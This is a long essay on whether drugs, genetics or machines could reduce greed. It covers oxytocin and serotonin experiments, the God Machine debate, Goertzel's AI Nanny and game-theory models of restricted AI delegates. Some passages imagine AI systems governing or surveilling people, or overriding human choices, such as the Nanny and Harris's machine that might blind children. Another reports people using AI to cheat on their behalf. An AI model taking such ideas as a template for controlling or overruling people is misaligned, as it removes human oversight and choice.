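Jim does best by doing the opposite of his partner. If his partner Jack, who has the same payoffs, reforms and keeps to the quota, Jim starts to overfish. Jack's score falls from 11 to 5 and Jim's rises from 5 to 11, so their combined score stays the same. Sam does best by copying his partner, Sally, so when she reforms, he keeps to the quota too, and both score 10. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a self-interested partner would cheat whether or not the other reformed. Douglas concluded that moral enhancement was unlikely to increase free-riding overall. For greed, the example implies that treating one person may do nothing for a group, or even leave the treated person worse off.

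In 2009 the philosopher Mark Walker proposed a "Genetic Virtue Project", which would use genetics to make future people more virtuous. Personality traits are partly heritable, and Walker reasoned that some of them make people behave better or worse. According to *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a 2014 review of the debate, he believes that humans are to some extent evil by nature, which limits what upbringing can achieve. His main defence is that any objection to choosing a child's character genetically also applies to moral education, which hardly anyone opposes. This defence only partly succeeds because, although children don't consent to their upbringing either, they can reject what their parents taught them more easily than they can change their genes.

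Embryo selection would also work slowly. Suppose a genetic score accounts for 1 per cent of the differences between people in some moral trait, and parents choose the highest-scoring of five embryos. On standard assumptions, their child would on average gain about 0.08 of a standard deviation, about the same as just over one point on an IQ test. The child would then take some 20 years to reach adulthood.

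### What AI would speed up

AI could help develop moral enhancement by suggesting drug molecules, finding genetic variants linked to behaviour and tailoring brain stimulation to each patient. Harris accused Persson and Savulescu of wanting to put cognitive enhancement on hold until moral enhancement was ready. They denied it and welcome faster science, because the research they want depends on scientific progress. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, also argue that holding back cognitive enhancement would threaten the development of moral enhancement.

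But the same tools could help someone design a pathogen, and the moral treatment might not arrive first. AI also can't speed up every stage of the research. If it takes five years to find a drug and eight to test it, an AI that finds one in six months shortens the process from 13 years to eight and a half. Researchers would still have to follow people for years to learn whether the effects lasted and what else the treatment changed.

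Anyone developing a drug for greed would also need a measurable outcome to test it against. Regulators generally approve drugs for diseases, and greed is not a recognised disease, although Keynes expected that people would one day refer it to specialists in mental illness. An AI can search for a drug that lowers blood pressure because doctors can measure blood pressure, but the experiments that advocates of moral drugs cite most often did not measure greed directly.

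### Oxytocin and the trust game

The best-known experiment concerns oxytocin, a hormone involved in childbirth, breastfeeding and social bonds. *Oxytocin increases trust in humans* (Kosfeld, Heinrichs and colleagues, 2005) reports an experiment in which male students in Zurich took a nasal spray of oxytocin or a placebo and, 50 minutes later, played a game for money. An investor and a trustee each started with 12 units. The investor could send the trustee 0, 4, 8 or 12 units, which the experimenters tripled. The trustee then returned as much as he liked. If the investor sent everything, the trustee had 48 units and could either selfishly keep them all or return 24, so that both ended with twice what they had started with.

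Of the 29 investors on oxytocin, 13 sent the maximum, compared with 6 of the 29 on the placebo. The average transfer was 9.6 units with oxytocin and 8.1 without, a difference worth 0.60 Swiss francs. When a random mechanism replaced the trustee, oxytocin made no difference, so it apparently had not just made the men more willing to take risks. But the evidence was thin. The researchers reported a probability of 0.029 from a one-sided test, which can detect an effect only in the expected direction. The more usual two-sided test would have given about 0.058, just above the conventional threshold of 0.05.

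The review *Oxytocin—a social peptide?* reported that six studies had failed to repeat the result by 2015. In *Failed Replication of Oxytocin Effects on Trust*, Lane, Mikolajczak and colleagues (2015) reported two failures to reproduce a different finding, that people on oxytocin were more willing to leave an envelope of confidential information open. In 2020 a team that included the original study's senior author, the economist Ernst Fehr, published a much larger replication. The team found no general effect and concluded that the simple claim that oxytocin increases trust "can no longer be endorsed".

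The 2020 data contained a hint that oxytocin might increase trust in men who were distrustful to begin with. Fehr and others tested this in a study published in August 2026, described in the University of Zurich's *Oxytocin Selectively Boosts Trust*. They recruited 359 men with a low disposition to trust, and those on oxytocin entrusted about 15 per cent more money to a stranger than those on the placebo. Combining these results with the earlier ones gave an increase of almost 17 per cent among 578 men. The researchers had stated their hypothesis in advance, so this is better evidence than the 2005 result, but it applies only to distrustful men.

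The trustees in the 2005 experiment are a better guide to greed than the investors, because they had the money in hand and would lose nothing by keeping it. Oxytocin did not make them return more. A drug that makes people more trusting but no more generous could even help greedy people. If it leads an investor to send 12 units instead of 8, a trustee who keeps everything ends up with 48 units instead of 36. Kosfeld and colleagues warned that selfish people might exploit the effect. They gave each man one dose and tested him within hours, so their results don't show whether the effect would last.

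### Serotonin, dopamine and the price of a shock

In an experiment published in 2015, the neuroscientist Molly Crockett and her colleagues came closer to testing greed by making people choose between money and somebody's pain. They gave 175 healthy volunteers a single dose of a drug or a placebo. The drug was citalopram, an antidepressant that acts on serotonin, for 89 of them and levodopa, a Parkinson's treatment that the body turns into dopamine, for the other 86. The volunteers then chose repeatedly between more money with more electric shocks and less money with fewer. The shocks were sometimes for the volunteer and sometimes for an anonymous stranger, but the volunteer always got the money.

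| Treatment | Money given up to spare oneself a shock | Money given up to spare a stranger a shock |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo | About 35p | About 44p |
| Citalopram | About 60p | About 73p |
| Levodopa | About 35p | About 35p |

On the placebo, people gave up more money to spare a stranger pain than to spare themselves. Levodopa removed the difference. Citalopram raised both amounts by roughly 70 per cent, which Crockett's team interpreted as a greater aversion to harm. But the amounts measure only how people weigh pain against money, so they would also have risen if citalopram had made money less attractive without changing how people felt about pain.

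In a 2010 experiment by Crockett, people on citalopram were less willing to approve of harming one person to save several in imagined dilemmas. They were also less likely to reject unfair offers in a game where one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. Players punish greed in this game by rejecting unfair offers, so a drug that makes people gentler might let greedy people get away with more.

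Crockett measured effects hours after a single dose. Millions of people take similar antidepressants for months or years, and if these drugs removed greed, the effect would probably be known by now.

There is more evidence that long-term treatment can increase the desire for gain. Some patients with Parkinson's disease start to gamble or shop compulsively when they take dopamine agonists, drugs that imitate dopamine. In a 2010 study of 3,090 patients, Daniel Weintraub and colleagues found compulsive gambling, buying, eating or sexual behaviour in about 17 per cent of those taking these drugs and 7 per cent of the others. The behaviour often fades when doctors reduce the dose. This suggests that drugs can affect something close to greed, but those that block dopamine tend to dull other motives too.

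Philosophers have also begun to consider psychedelics, and *Psychedelics as moral bioenhancers* sets out a plan for reviewing the ethical arguments on both sides.

### Whether greed is a separate trait

Psychologists have tried to measure greed with questionnaires. In 2015 Terri Seuntjens, Marcel Zeelenberg and colleagues in the Netherlands published a scale of seven statements about traits such as always wanting more and never being fully satisfied, however much one has. These traits are close to greed in the strict sense. People with high scores tended to be more envious and materialistic and to keep more for themselves in games about dividing money. The scale overlapped only partly with older measures, so it seems to capture something they miss.

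A questionnaire can distinguish a trait from others even if the trait has no separate cause in the brain. Psychologists could measure punctuality reliably, but it probably depends on memory, anxiety, habit and respect for other people, so no drug would change only punctuality. Greed may likewise have several causes. One person may accumulate wealth because he fears poverty, another because he enjoys winning. Greedy people may also answer the questionnaire dishonestly, especially if a high score means treatment.

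Researchers could test behaviour instead. In experiments published in 2013, Christopher Hsee and colleagues let people either listen to pleasant music or earn chocolates by listening to an unpleasant noise. Participants could eat the chocolates only on the spot. Those with a high earning rate earned more than twice as many as they ate. Giving people a drug or a placebo before such a task would test greed more directly than the trust game does, since they would be working for things they could not use. Some, though, might earn too many only because they misjudged their appetite.

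### Whether removing greed would remove ambition

Research partly supports Bartlett's suggestion that people owe some of their achievements to the drive for more. Using a survey of 2,367 Dutch people, Karlijn Hoyer, Zeelenberg and Seger Breugelmans found that greedier people had higher household incomes but were less satisfied with their lives.

If greed makes people work harder, curing it might make them poorer. But the survey doesn't show that greed produced the income. Growing up or working among rich people might make someone greedier, and some people raise their incomes by taking from others, which adds nothing to what society produces. Greedy people might want treatment for their own sake, given the finding about satisfaction.

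In 2012 Timothy Judge and John Kammeyer-Mueller published a study of ambition in 717 highly able Americans whom researchers had followed for decades. The more ambitious ones got more education, more prestigious jobs and higher pay, and were, if anything, slightly more satisfied with their lives. Both greed and ambition went with higher income, but only greed went with lower satisfaction. The studies of greed and ambition used different measures on very different groups, so this is only weak evidence that people can have one trait without the other.

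The answer also depends on what people mean by greed. The Dutch researchers define it as wanting more and not being satisfied. The German psychologists Patrick Mussel and Johannes Hewig also emphasise gaining at other people's expense. A stamp collector who can never have enough but pays a fair price for every stamp is greedy by the first definition and perhaps not by the second.

Two company founders might both work 80 hours a week for different reasons. One wants to develop a cheap malaria vaccine and would be delighted if a rival did it first. The other wants to be the richest person in the country. A drug that reduced all striving by a fifth would slow the first founder's work as much as the second's. A drug that made people content with success would be better targeted, because the first founder would keep working until the vaccine was ready, but she might then feel no need to start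 on tuberculosis. Some people do good because they are never satisfied, so an ideal treatment would have to change what they want more of without weakening their drive. No drug tested so far is nearly that precise.

### Flawed people choosing the cure

Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Moral enhancement wont work for the very reason it is claimed* (2014) raises the "bootstrapping problem". Persson and Savulescu want to enhance people because people are morally deficient, but somebody would have to decide which motives to strengthen, in whom and by how much. A policy written by unenhanced people will carry their defects, and if they enhance people before writing one, they have nothing to guide the enhancement.

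Taken literally, this argument would also rule out moral improvements that do happen. Flawed parents bring up children who are better than they are, and legislators who take bribes have sometimes passed good laws against bribery. Douglas gives the example of a neo-Nazi who goes to an anti-Semitic rally for racist reasons, but is so sickened by the other marchers that he leaves with better motives and much less hatred of Jews. In *Moral Hard‐Wiring and Moral Enhancement*, Persson and Savulescu (2017) add another reply, defining moral enhancement as strengthening people's motivation to do what they already think just and beneficial. On this view, people need only know what is right to design the treatment, and most can recognise selfishness even while giving in to it. A society could also start with small, reversible treatments and let those who benefit help to judge the next ones.

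The replies are less convincing when the designers have something to gain. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues in *Better living through chemistry* that whoever controls such a technology has power over the people it changes, and that misuse is much more likely than good use. An employer, for example, would profit from a drug against greed that made his staff content with low wages, as long as he did not take it himself. If 999 of the valley's 1,000 farmers took the cure and Fred did not, he could buy their land more cheaply. Requiring the owners and officials to take the treatment first would help, but they are the people best able to refuse.

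Douglas (2011) grants in *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation* that the risk of changing emotions for the worse might become a more troubling objection. Harris also objected that moral drugs would take away the freedom to do wrong. Berber (2025) notes in *AI-Aided Moral Enhancement* that some philosophers now prefer advice from AI, partly to avoid altering bodies.

### Moral progress without biology

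The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell share much of Persson and Savulescu's view of evolution, but think the pair have underestimated what institutions and education can do. Buchanan and Powell agree that people evolved to favour their own group, but argue that how strongly they do so depends on their surroundings. They compare this with certain water fleas, which grow armour only if they detect chemical traces of a predator in the water where they develop. People likewise become hostile to outsiders when they meet signs of danger such as disease, scarcity or violence. In safer conditions they can extend their concern much further, as they did when they abolished slavery. Better institutions can create those conditions, so drugs are unlikely to be necessary or very effective.

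This also supports the argument from plenty. If hostility to outsiders is a response to scarcity, machines that end scarcity should make people kinder. Buchanan and Powell call inclusive morality a "luxury good". In their 2017 reply, Persson and Savulescu deny that plenty is enough. They point out that nepotism thrives in palaces and rich societies, because families there still compete for positional goods such as power and status. They add that the water-flea model cannot explain why people neglect future generations, who threaten nobody.

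They also doubt how deep the progress goes. Rich democracies profess equal respect for everyone, but only a few give the 0.7 per cent of national income in aid that the United Nations asked for decades ago. Laws can make selfish people behave well by threatening punishment, but in a democracy voters first have to elect politicians who will pass them.

This last reply also counts against bioenhancement, because voters would have to accept moral drugs too. A majority that refuses to pay a tax to help foreigners or future generations seems unlikely to take a drug that would make it want to pay. A law can also restrain a greedy minority without their agreement, whereas a voluntary drug works only on people who take it.

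The two sides disagree less than their exchanges suggest. Buchanan and Powell accept biomedical treatment as one possible tool among several, and Persson and Savulescu say they never claimed it was the most important. *On the use of evolutionary mismatch theories in debating human prosociality* argues that where a disposition came from ultimately matters less than whether it is undesirable and how people could change it. For greed, institutions have the better record so far. No drug has yet been shown to reduce it, while taxes, competition law and rules against bribery limit what greedy people can take, even if they leave the desire untouched.

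## Machines that take away the option to do wrong: proposals since 2012

*Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine* (Savulescu and Persson, 2012) imagines a machine that would take away the option to do wrong. It would work even on people who refuse to take a moral drug, and it would stop people who intend to break the law, whereas a law can only threaten them.

Savulescu and Persson's God Machine is a computer that reads every human mind and can change any thought within nanoseconds, without the thinker noticing. It intervenes only when someone is about to do something gravely wrong, such as murder, torture or rape. A would-be murderer changes his mind or forgets the idea. They do not expect anyone to build the machine in the foreseeable future. They use it to answer John Harris, who had objected that moral bioenhancement would destroy the freedom on which virtue depends.

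### The freedom to fall

Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, took his argument from *Paradise Lost*, where Milton's God says that he made man able to stand but "free to fall". Harris argues that God could have made it impossible for people to sin, but then they would not have been free. In his view, someone who knows what is right still has to choose to do it, and he deserves no credit for good conduct if he has no choice.

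Harris wants people to improve through a good upbringing, wide reading and practice in imagining how their conduct feels to others, perhaps with help from treatments that improve thinking in general. These methods can teach people why theft is wrong while leaving them able to steal.

Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, reply with a case based on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's work. Suppose a woman finds a wallet, weighs the reasons and decides to return it. Unknown to her, a mechanism in her brain would have forced that decision on her if she had been about to keep the money. The mechanism never had to act, and she decided for the same reasons as any other honest person, so she seems to deserve the same praise, even though she could not have decided otherwise. If so, virtue requires acting for good reasons but does not require the option of acting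 badly. The God Machine would put everyone in her position, though only for the gravest acts, and it would never have to intervene in most people's decisions.

Harris compared such a person to someone who is not free to leave a room because the door is locked, even though they don't know it. Persson and Savulescu replied that someone who prefers to stay and never tries the door still stays freely.

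Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, then gave examples of freedoms that matter even if nobody uses them. A man is proud of his passport and the freedom it gives him, but officials have secretly cancelled it. Harris thinks it would be odd to say this did him no harm as long as he never tried to travel. Some seriously ill people hoard painkillers so that they can end their lives if they need to. If the machine secretly replaced the pills with sugar, they would lose that choice, even if they all died naturally without ever trying to use them.

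Harris is right that people can lose a freedom without noticing, but his examples all involve things that people have good reason to want, and few people value being able to commit murder. Persson and Savulescu also accept that interference is bad in itself, so they limit the machine to preventing acts that would do more harm than the interference. Frankfurt's case suggests that a good person would still deserve praise under the machine, though Harris's cases suggest that she might have lost something else. How much that loss matters depends on which options the machine removes.

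*Objections to the God Machine Thought Experiment* argues that, in practice, people could not justifiably praise themselves or others for refraining from terrible acts. For example, if a man decides not to kill his rival, neither of them can tell whether the decision was his own.

Harris also worried that the machine would stop people from learning from their moral mistakes. Persson and Savulescu reply that people could still learn from petty theft and tax evasion. For worse crimes, they quote Ivan in Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*, who describes parents abusing their small daughter and asks why anyone should have to know good and evil "when it costs so much", which here means a child suffering so that her abusers might learn.

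### What the law already takes away

Savulescu and Persson argued in 2012 that people would lose little if a machine made serious crime impossible. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement* quotes their claim that "We are not free to commit serious crime even now", because the law already forbids it on pain of punishment. They also think the absence of victims would outweigh any loss.

They later conceded that the machine goes further than the law, since it makes murder impossible rather than just forbidden. The difference matters most when the law or the machine is wrong. A machine that prevented every killing would have stopped the German officers who tried to kill Hitler with a bomb at his headquarters in July 1944, but it would also have stopped the killings he ordered. It would therefore be tolerable only if it exempted nobody, and the people who controlled it would have the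 strongest reasons to exempt themselves.

In the interview *To Be Human is to Be Better* (Savulescu and Giannopoulou, 2025), Savulescu also compares the machine with prison, since prisoners are not free to abuse children or murder people either. But courts normally convict people of something they have done, whereas the machine acts before they have done anything. Savulescu's other example is closer to ordinary law. He imagines an ankle bracelet that detects when an adult is about to abuse a child and immobilises him until the police arrive. The bracelet does not alter his thoughts, and he knows that it has immobilised him, so he can complain if it has made a mistake.

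Robert Sparrow objects that the machine would leave people unfree even if it never interfered with them. *Better living through chemistry* borrows an example from the political philosopher Philip Pettit, in which a slave has a kind master who never interferes with him. The slave is still not free, because everything he does depends on his master's continuing kindness. A machine that can change a murderous intention can change any other intention too. Sparrow concludes that everyone under it would be in the slave's position, including people who never think of harming anyone.

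Persson and Savulescu reject Harris's comparison of the machine with slavery. They compare it instead with a social contract, under which citizens accept some laws and keep extensive freedom. Their reply covers what the machine does, but doesn't address how its power could be abused. Police could also abuse their power, but judges can rule against them, and the police cannot rewrite the judges' thoughts as the machine could.

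### Whether a prevented thief is less greedy

The God Machine would hardly affect greed, because it does not prevent petty theft or tax evasion. A farmer could buy up his neighbours' farms one at a time, waiting for a bad harvest to get the last ones cheaply, without the machine ever intervening.

Suppose its makers lowered the threshold to include theft, and the machine changed a shop assistant's mind as he was about to take £500 from the till. His employer would still have the money, which is a real benefit, but the assistant would want it as much as before. *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* points out that someone who loses only the freedom to act may keep his immoral motives. Such a person has not become morally better by Douglas's definition, which requires better motives. Sparrow gives the example of a sedative gas that stops an assault, which nobody would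 call moral enhancement. Persson and Savulescu say the mechanism in Frankfurt's case is not moral enhancement either, because it does not strengthen anyone's motivation to do right.

Unlike the gas, the machine changes something in the thief's mind. But an intention to rob a till is a plan, and greed is the lasting desire that keeps producing such plans. If the machine also removed the desire, it would be a treatment for greed and would raise the same questions as a drug, about ambition and about who chooses the cure. After years of changing his mind at the last moment, the assistant might come to think of himself as honest and perhaps become so, or he might equally wonder why he never carries out his plans.

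Much of the harm that greedy people do is legal, so preventing theft may be enough for someone who cares mainly about its victims, but it would leave this other harm in place. A machine could prevent legal harm only by deciding how much land, money or power is too much, which legislatures decide now. Sparrow thinks that removing institutional incentives for selfishness would improve people's conduct more than any biomedical programme. Removing them would also affect people who act greedily only because their jobs reward it.

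### Letting a machine govern

In a 2012 article in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, the American AI researcher Ben Goertzel asked whether humanity should build an "AI Nanny" to delay the singularity until people understood it better. The Nanny would be somewhat more intelligent than humans and would govern them externally, with access to a worldwide surveillance system and control of a large force of robots. Its tasks would include abolishing disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of ordinary goods, and preventing anyone from developing technologies that threatened its work.

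Goertzel added several limits. The Nanny would be strongly inhibited from changing its own goals or rapidly increasing its intelligence. It would avoid actions that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew about them in advance, and it would listen to thoughtful people who believed it had misunderstood its goals. It would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. Goertzel offered this as an idea worth studying and did not claim it was certainly the best course.

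The Nanny would provide abundance and also police people, so a greedy person would have more goods and fewer ways to take other people's.

Others want machines to replace politicians because politicians are self-interested. Gawdat's forecast depends on such a handover, and a few candidates have campaigned on the idea. In 2018 Michihito Matsuda ran for mayor of Tama, a city in western Tokyo, promising that AI would make policy fairly. He came third with about 4,000 votes. In 2024 Victor Miller promised to let a chatbot make his decisions if he became mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, and won about 3 per cent of the vote in the primary.

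In a 2018 talk, the physicist César Hidalgo suggested a different way to replace politicians. Each citizen would have a software agent that learned their views and voted on laws based on them. This would remove the self-interest of representatives, but a greedy citizen's agent would presumably vote greedily.

The idea looks more popular in opinion surveys than in the elections. IE University in Madrid found in 2019 that a quarter of Europeans were at least somewhat in favour of letting an AI make important decisions about running their country. In 2021 it asked about giving some national parliamentarians' seats to an algorithm. 51 per cent of Europeans were in favour, including 66 per cent in Spain and 59 per cent in Italy, while 69 per cent of Britons were against. Outside Europe, 75 per cent of Chinese respondents supported the idea and 60 per cent of Americans opposed it.

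The two surveys used different questions, so they do not show that support doubled in two years. In 2019 the Dutch were the most supportive Europeans, with 43 per cent in favour, but in 2021 a majority of them opposed the algorithm. Both surveys were carried out before ChatGPT, when few respondents had ever talked to a capable AI. Some supporters may only have been expressing their opinion of politicians.

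Albania has gone furthest towards putting the idea into practice. In September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella as a minister and said that it would take over decisions about public contracts to keep corruption out. A government agency had developed Diella, and that December a court placed the agency's director and her deputy under house arrest while prosecutors investigated claims that they had rigged tenders. They may be innocent, but the case shows the weakness of the plan, since the people who write the system's criteria may still have a personal interest in which companies win contracts.

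Savulescu himself does not want to be governed this way. He told Giannopoulou that AI could help people deliberate and act for them in emergencies when there is no time to think. But he called it "deeply dehumanizing" for a machine to decide what is best for someone, because people have to take responsibility for their own lives.

### Who sets the aims and who corrects the errors

Harris asked how anyone would regulate, challenge or review the God Machine. Persson and Savulescu suggested that an elected assembly could review it regularly. One permanent list would contain acts the machine prevents, such as killing and torturing innocent people who do not consent, and another would contain acts it allows. The assembly could change the rules only for acts on neither list, for example by banning one that had become common. The machine would change the members' minds if they were about to alter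 either list.

They defend this limit on democracy by saying that Germany democratically elected Hitler in 1933. In fact, President Hindenburg appointed him chancellor after the Nazi Party won about a third of the vote in the last free election. Hitler then destroyed the institutions that might have removed him. This history supports limiting what a majority may do, but it also supports keeping the power to remove whoever is in charge.

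Constitutions already prevent an ordinary majority from removing some rights. But citizens who want to change a constitution can argue openly for the change and see who agrees. If the assembly voted unanimously to keep torture on the forbidden list, nobody could tell whether its members believed in the ban or the machine had adjusted them.

The permanent lists would also contain words that people have to interpret. Almost everyone agrees that it is wrong to kill innocent people, but some legislatures regard abortion as such a killing and others regard it as a woman's right. The machine would prevent abortions under one reading and ignore them under the other, and whoever chose the reading first might fix it permanently. Sixty years ago, English law treated sex between men as a crime. A parliament that believed it was gravely wrong could have given the machine the task of preventing it. Men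 would then have changed their minds without knowing why, and they could not have campaigned against a law if they no longer noticed what it had taken from them.

Goertzel's proposal does better on this test because the Nanny's rule would end after two centuries, although a mistake could last that long. The Nanny would also listen to people who thought it had misread its goals, but they could not overrule it. If the goals themselves were wrong, its inhibition against changing them would preserve the error.

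Even with the right aims, the machine would make mistakes. Suppose one million of the world's eight billion people are about to commit a grave crime in a given year, and the machine detects 99.9 per cent of them and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everybody else. It would then change the minds of 999,000 would-be offenders and nearly eight million innocent people, so about eight of every nine interventions would be errors. Some errors would do little harm, but others might stop a woman from fighting off an attacker or a surgeon from making a cut that would save a life. The innocent people would not appeal, because they would not know that the machine had changed their minds.

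Savulescu acknowledged to Giannopoulou that real God Machines would be imperfect, as courts are, and that misuse could restrict people's freedom enormously. He thinks that Singapore, where he lives, strikes a reasonable balance between surveillance and freedom, but that the balance "could easily swing the wrong way".

Harris's more basic fear is that a machine able to make fine moral distinctions would have to think for itself, and its makers could not rely on it to follow their programme. It might conclude that people fall into temptation through their eyes and their pleasures, and engineer future children to be blind and incapable of sexual pleasure. He argues that, on Persson and Savulescu's account of freedom, these children would be no less free, because they would not know what they were missing. The example is far-fetched, but it resembles Yudkowsky's worry about a machine that protects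 human survival and ignores everything else.

### An AI that can only cooperate

The God Machine and the Nanny would control people whether or not they agreed. In *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, Ao and Wu (2026) study a restraint that people choose for themselves. In their model, released in November 2026, AI agents deal with one another on their users' behalf, and a user can choose an agent that cannot cheat.

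The model pairs people at random to play a Prisoner's Dilemma once. In Ao and Wu's illustration, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, he gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Some players are selfish and count only these points. The others are conditional cooperators, who also value mutual cooperation for its own sake. Ao and Wu represent this as a moral benefit worth another 3, so mutual cooperation is worth 6 to these players, more than the 5 they could get by defecting. Players cannot see which type their partner is.

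Without AI, mistrust can keep conditional cooperators from cooperating. Suppose they are 40 per cent of the population, and one of them is deciding what to do. If all the other conditional cooperators cooperated, she could expect 2.4 from cooperating, because she would get 6 from them and nothing from everyone else. She could expect 2.6 from defecting, because she would get 5 and 1 instead. So they all defect, and everybody gets 1. Cooperation is worthwhile only if conditional cooperators make up at least half of the population.

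Each player chooses an AI before the game, and both can see the other's choice. The "moral AI" can only cooperate, while the unrestricted AI can cooperate or defect. A conditional cooperator who meets a user of the moral AI knows that the other side will cooperate, so she cooperates too. A selfish player defects, so he never chooses the moral AI. If conditional cooperators make up less than half of the population, two users of the unrestricted AI who meet will both defect.

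The first person to adopt the moral AI gets 6 instead of 1 when she meets a conditional cooperator, and 0 instead of 1 when she meets a selfish player. Adopting it is therefore worthwhile if conditional cooperators make up more than one sixth of the population. Without AI, cooperation requires them to make up half.

At a 40 per cent share, 70 per cent of conditional cooperators adopt the moral AI. The rest keep the unrestricted AI because it protects them from selfish players and they can already cooperate with the adopters. At this level of adoption, both choices are worth 2.4 to a conditional cooperator, including the moral benefit.

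### Why the selfish gain more

Ao and Wu's formulas give the following average material payoffs, which leave out the moral benefit.

| Conditional cooperators in the population | Share of them using the moral AI | Their average payoff | Average payoff of the selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70% | 1.31 | 2.12 |
| 30% | 53% | 1.10 | 1.64 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.98 | 1.16 |
| One sixth | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

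At 40 per cent, both groups do better than the 1 point everyone would get without AI. But the selfish gain much more, because they can cheat everyone who has given up the ability to cheat back.

Ao and Wu then assume that whichever type earns more becomes more common over time. The selfish therefore increase, which leaves conditional cooperators with fewer partners worth cooperating with, so fewer of them choose the moral AI. By the time conditional cooperators have fallen to 20 per cent of the population, their material payoff is slightly lower than if the AI had never existed. Their share stops falling at one sixth, when nobody uses the moral AI any longer and everyone defects.

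Without the AI, everyone would also have defected, but both types would have earned 1 point, so conditional cooperators would still have been 40 per cent of the population. The AI made people behave better for a while but left fewer people who want to behave well.

Vinge worried that competition would favour machines without strict rules, and the American AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks raised the same concern in 2023. In Ao and Wu's model, by contrast, people want the restricted AI because it is restricted, but it fails because its success changes the population that wanted it.

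Conditional cooperators decline less when the moral AI is less visible, because an adopter gains nothing from a restriction that her partner cannot see. If each player recognises the other's AI only half the time, adoption ends sooner and conditional cooperators stop declining at a third of the population. If the restriction instead fails one time in five, adopters can sometimes protect themselves, so they keep using the AI for longer and conditional cooperators fall to a seventh of the population.

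### The right to refuse

In the basic model, people have to deal with whomever they meet. Ao and Wu also consider a version in which people can refuse after seeing the other side's AI. Suppose each player gets half a point without a deal, and everyone uses the moral AI and refuses anyone who doesn't. A selfish player who switched to the unrestricted AI would get half a point instead of 3, so he keeps the moral AI. Everyone cooperates and earns 3, so neither type has an advantage.

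Much of commerce already works in a similar way. A buyer who doesn't trust a seller can insist on an escrow service, which holds the payment until the goods arrive, and a seller who refuses loses the sale. As with the prevented thief, only the seller's conduct has changed, and he may be as greedy as ever. But he accepted the restraint in order to trade, and nobody interfered with his mind.

The right to refuse doesn't guarantee this outcome. Whenever conditional cooperators make up more than one sixth of the population, the model with the same half-point for refusing also allows outcomes in which the selfish earn more. Some such outcomes exist even when the cooperators' share is between one twelfth and one sixth, where nobody would adopt the moral AI in the basic model. Conditional cooperators never earn more than the selfish in any outcome. Refusal can therefore stop the decline but not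 reverse it, and the model does not predict which outcome people would reach.

### What real populations might do

Ao and Wu's paper is a preprint, so other researchers may still find mistakes in it. Even if every proof is correct, the result follows from assumptions that real populations may not meet.

The model's most important assumption is that higher earnings make a type more common. The richest people do not generally have the most children, so selfishness would have to spread mainly because others imitate people who do well. People sometimes do this, but they also imitate those they admire, and parents and schools teach children not to cheat. The model also treats each person's type as fixed, although a good experience of cooperating might make someone more willing to cooperate again. It also has no timescale, so the decline could take ten years or a thousand.

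Real people also meet again, and can warn others about a cheat or take him to court. This reduces the profits from selfishness that drive the decline. The payoffs are also illustrative. Experiments suggest that many people are conditional cooperators, but nobody has measured the size of the moral benefit, so the value of 3 is an assumption.

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described players who submit programs that can read one another's code before acting. Such a program can cooperate with a copy of itself and defect against anything else. An AI delegate that worked this way would let its user make a credible promise without being exploited. A selfish person might choose it too, because he could get the benefits of cooperation only by giving up the chance to cheat.

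People might not want an honest delegate. In experiments that Nils Köbis and colleagues published in 2025, participants could earn more by misreporting the roll of a die. About 95 per cent were honest when they reported it themselves, but fewer than one in six chose complete honesty when they could give an AI a general goal anywhere between accuracy and profit. This let them ask for profit without telling the AI to lie.

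## AI as moral adviser: designs and experiments since 2015

The people in Köbis's experiments used an AI to do something that most of them would not do themselves. An artificial moral adviser would leave the action to the person and try to improve their decision. Unlike the God Machine, it would allow users to ignore advice they dislike, so greedy people could ignore it too.

Philosophers have proposed four main designs. In 2015 Julian Savulescu, who had already argued for drugs to make people more moral, and Hannah Maslen proposed a system that monitors a person's body, surroundings and conduct, and gives advice based on that person's own values. Klincewicz (2016) thought this too weak and, in *Artificial Intelligence as a Means to Moral Enhancement*, proposed a machine that argues with its user. In 2018 Savulescu and Alberto Giubilini described an adviser that applies principles the user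 has chosen. Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers objected that such machines do too much of the thinking, and in 2019 they proposed one that mainly asks questions, as Socrates did. *Artificial Moral Advisors* (Liu, Moore and colleagues, 2022) criticises Savulescu and Giubilini's design from the standpoint of psychology.

| Design | Before a decision | At the decision | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savulescu and Maslen | The user gives weights to a list of values | The machine warns of tiredness or bias, scores the options and recommends one | It adjusts the weights to fit what the user did |
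| Klincewicz | Engineers build in one or more ethical theories | The machine recommends an act and gives reasons | If the user resists, it argues further |
| Giubilini and Savulescu | The user chooses principles, within limits that experts set | The machine applies the principles to the facts and recommends an act | The user may rethink the principles |
| Lara and Deckers | The user supplies no list of values | The machine asks for the user's view and tests it | It helps the user carry out the decision |

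### A landlord who could double the rent

Suppose a man called Martin owns ten flats outright. One of his tenants, a cleaner with a young son, takes home £1,500 a month and pays £600 of it in rent. Her lease is about to end, and Martin could legally charge £1,200, which someone else would pay. She could not live on the remaining £300, so she would have to leave and her son would have to change schools. Martin doesn't need the extra £7,200 a year, but he wants an eleventh flat, and after that he will want a twelfth.

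To use Savulescu and Maslen's machine, Martin would first weight a list of values between 0 and 1. In the passages Klincewicz quotes, the list includes legality, family, fairness, helping others and not harming them. For each decision, the machine would score every option on each value, from −1 if the option fully compromises the value to 1 if it fully upholds it. The weights would then amplify or shrink the scores. The simplest way is to multiply each score by its weight and add up the results. The figures below, which are invented, compare Martin with a kinder landlord.

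| Value | Martin's weight | Kinder landlord's weight | Score for doubling the rent | Score for leaving it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legality | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Family | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Not harming others | 0.3 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
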